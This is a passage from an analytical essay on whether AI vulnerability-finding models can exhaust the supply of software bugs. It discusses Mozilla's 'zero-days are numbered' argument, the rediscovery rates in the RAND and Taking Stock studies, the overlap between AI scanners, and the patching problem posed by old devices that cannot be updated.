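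Their conclusion depends on how large the supply of vulnerabilities is compared with what AI can find in a few months. Their figures date from before AI agents could search whole codebases. A much faster searcher could exhaust a supply that looked endless in 2022. But a fast search that misses some kinds of vulnerability would also seem to exhaust the supply, because it would stop finding new ones while those remained.

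### Mozilla's argument about human experts

Mozilla thinks the supply is limited and that defenders can get through it. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, from April 2026, makes its case after the fixes in Firefox 150. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers know about before the software's developers do. The argument goes as follows:

1. Fuzzers and other automatic tools found some bugs cheaply, but only expert humans could find others.
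2. This gap favoured attackers, who could spend months of expensive human work on finding a single bug. Defenders could not afford to search everything that way.
3. Mythos Preview can find every category of vulnerability that humans can find, at every level of complexity Mozilla has seen.
4. All discoveries therefore become cheap, and attackers lose the advantage of concentrating their effort.
5. The number of defects is finite, so defenders can finally find them all.

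Applied to the example codebase, the first two steps describe a defender with a blind spot that the attacker doesn't share. Closing the gap turns the zeros in the half-and-half case into positive success rates, which would be a large gain even if the new rates were low.

The third step is harder to establish, because a model can find bugs in every category and still miss others in the same categories. A direct test would take vulnerabilities that human researchers had found independently and count how many the model also found in the same version of Firefox. Mozilla reported 22 fixes from a search with Claude Opus 4.6 and 271 from a later search with Mythos Preview. The first 22 fixes had already shipped by the second search, so the figures don't measure how much the two models' findings would overlap. A reader commenting on LWN's *Firefox* (2026) also objected that Mozilla had not run both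 models on the same code under the same conditions.

Future models could also find kinds of bugs that current models miss. Mozilla doubts this, because it says an elite human researcher could have found every bug it has seen from the model, and developers design Firefox so that humans can reason about it. If the best human researchers can already find nearly every kind of bug, later models should find few new kinds. Mozilla does see a risk that AI-written code could become too complicated for people to understand and produce more complicated bugs.

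### How often searchers find the same vulnerability

Most direct measurements of overlap are from before AI agents. Two studies from 2017 reached quite different figures. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) presented RAND research on a private stockpile of zero-days. It measured a collision rate, the share of vulnerabilities that somebody else independently discovered and disclosed within a given time. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) measured how often separate parties rediscovered vulnerabilities in several products. The table uses the revised *Taking Stock* figures from October 2017 because the July version contained two mistakes, which Herr and Schneier (2017) acknowledged in *What You See Is What You Get*.

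| Study | What it covered | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, as CyberScoop reported it | Private stockpile, after 90 days | 0.87% |
| | After one year | 5.7% |
| | After 14 years | 40% |
| Herr and colleagues | All products in the study | 12.7% |
| | Chrome, 2009–2017 | 10.8% |
| | Android, 2016–2017 | 21.9% |

The RAND figures roughly match Anderson's story. An attacker who found one of these vulnerabilities had about a 94% chance that nobody else would disclose it within a year. If others had disclosed 5.7% of the remaining vulnerabilities every year, 56% would have been disclosed after 14 years, but the actual figure was 40%. The ones that lasted were probably harder to find than the rest, which is consistent with vulnerabilities varying in difficulty.

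The two studies measure different things. A stockpile contains vulnerabilities that somebody chose to keep, perhaps because others seemed unlikely to find them. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first disclosure, possibly because several people were looking at the same new code or using the same new technique.

Neither study shows how often attackers secretly find vulnerabilities that defenders know about. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes this point about the RAND data, which it also calls small and possibly unusual. The VEP is the US government's process for deciding whether to disclose a vulnerability.

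Overlap may also fall as software matures. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* reports on a model of the vulnerability market in which attackers and defenders had 9% of bugs in common in young software and 0.8% in mature products. This would make sense if the easy bugs that everyone finds disappear first.

AI systems that search the same code overlap much more in what they find. The 78% overlap between a small and a large model in IBM's Pillow experiment is probably near the upper end of the range, because both models judged the same list of candidates.

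The wolfSSL test is more informative because it compared separate scanners. IBM's system found 35 of the 64 vulnerabilities and all five configurations together found 43, so the other scanners added at most 8. OpenAI's Codex scanner found 22, so IBM's system must have found at least 14 of those, or 64%. If the two scanners' results were independent, IBM's system would be expected to find about 55% of them, the same share it found of all 64. By the same calculation, IBM's system found at least 7 of the 15 vulnerabilities that Anthropic's scanner found.

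The high figures for AI come from tests in which every system searched the same program, so they don't mean that attackers with AI now lose most of their discoveries. The human figures come from settings where an attacker could usually choose code that no defender had examined closely. Much of the difference may therefore come from how densely the code was searched, and it would apply only where defenders do search. The tests also didn't include an attacker who was trying to find what the other systems had missed.

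### New code and old devices

All these models treat a program as a fixed stock of vulnerabilities, but developers keep adding code. Anderson notes in a textbook chapter that a system's quality can settle at a constant level when new bugs arrive as fast as testers remove old ones. Suppose the example codebase gains two vulnerabilities a month, each with a success rate of 0.3, and the owner runs one pass a month and fixes what it finds. The number left after each pass settles at about 4.7. At a success rate of 0.6, it settles at about 1.3. If the AI model cannot find half of the new vulnerabilities, one more accumulates every month without limit.

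Searching new code before release is cheaper than repeatedly searching the whole codebase. If 50 files change in a month, five runs on each cost $2,500 and, at a success rate of 0.3 per run, find 83% of the new vulnerabilities before attackers can use them. Chauvin expects this to become the normal way to use AI, with most new code shipping largely free of vulnerabilities. Schneier (2026), in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, also thinks defenders will have the advantage in new software, although the remaining flaws will be subtle and therefore more valuable to attackers.

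Older software is a bigger problem because the overlap calculation assumes that a vulnerability is gone once the defender has found it. Many industrial machines and household devices rarely or never get updates, and some cannot accept them. After five passes over the example codebase with equal difficulties, the owner has fixed 16.6 of the 20 vulnerabilities, but a device still running the old version contains all 20.

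An attacker who targets that device may not need to search at all. Comparing the old version with the new one shows what the developers changed, which points to the 16.6 vulnerabilities they fixed. The defender's search has therefore made the attack easier, and high overlap protects only updated devices.

Chauvin expects 2026 and 2027 to be difficult years, even though defenders should benefit in the end. Chauvin reports that in 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added around 240 vulnerabilities to its list of those known to be exploited, while about 4,000 published vulnerabilities were rated critical. Chauvin thinks attackers mostly lacked the time to exploit the others, and AI that writes exploits could give them that time. For devices that nobody can patch, Schneier suggests putting an AI monitor in front of the vulnerable software to block malicious input.
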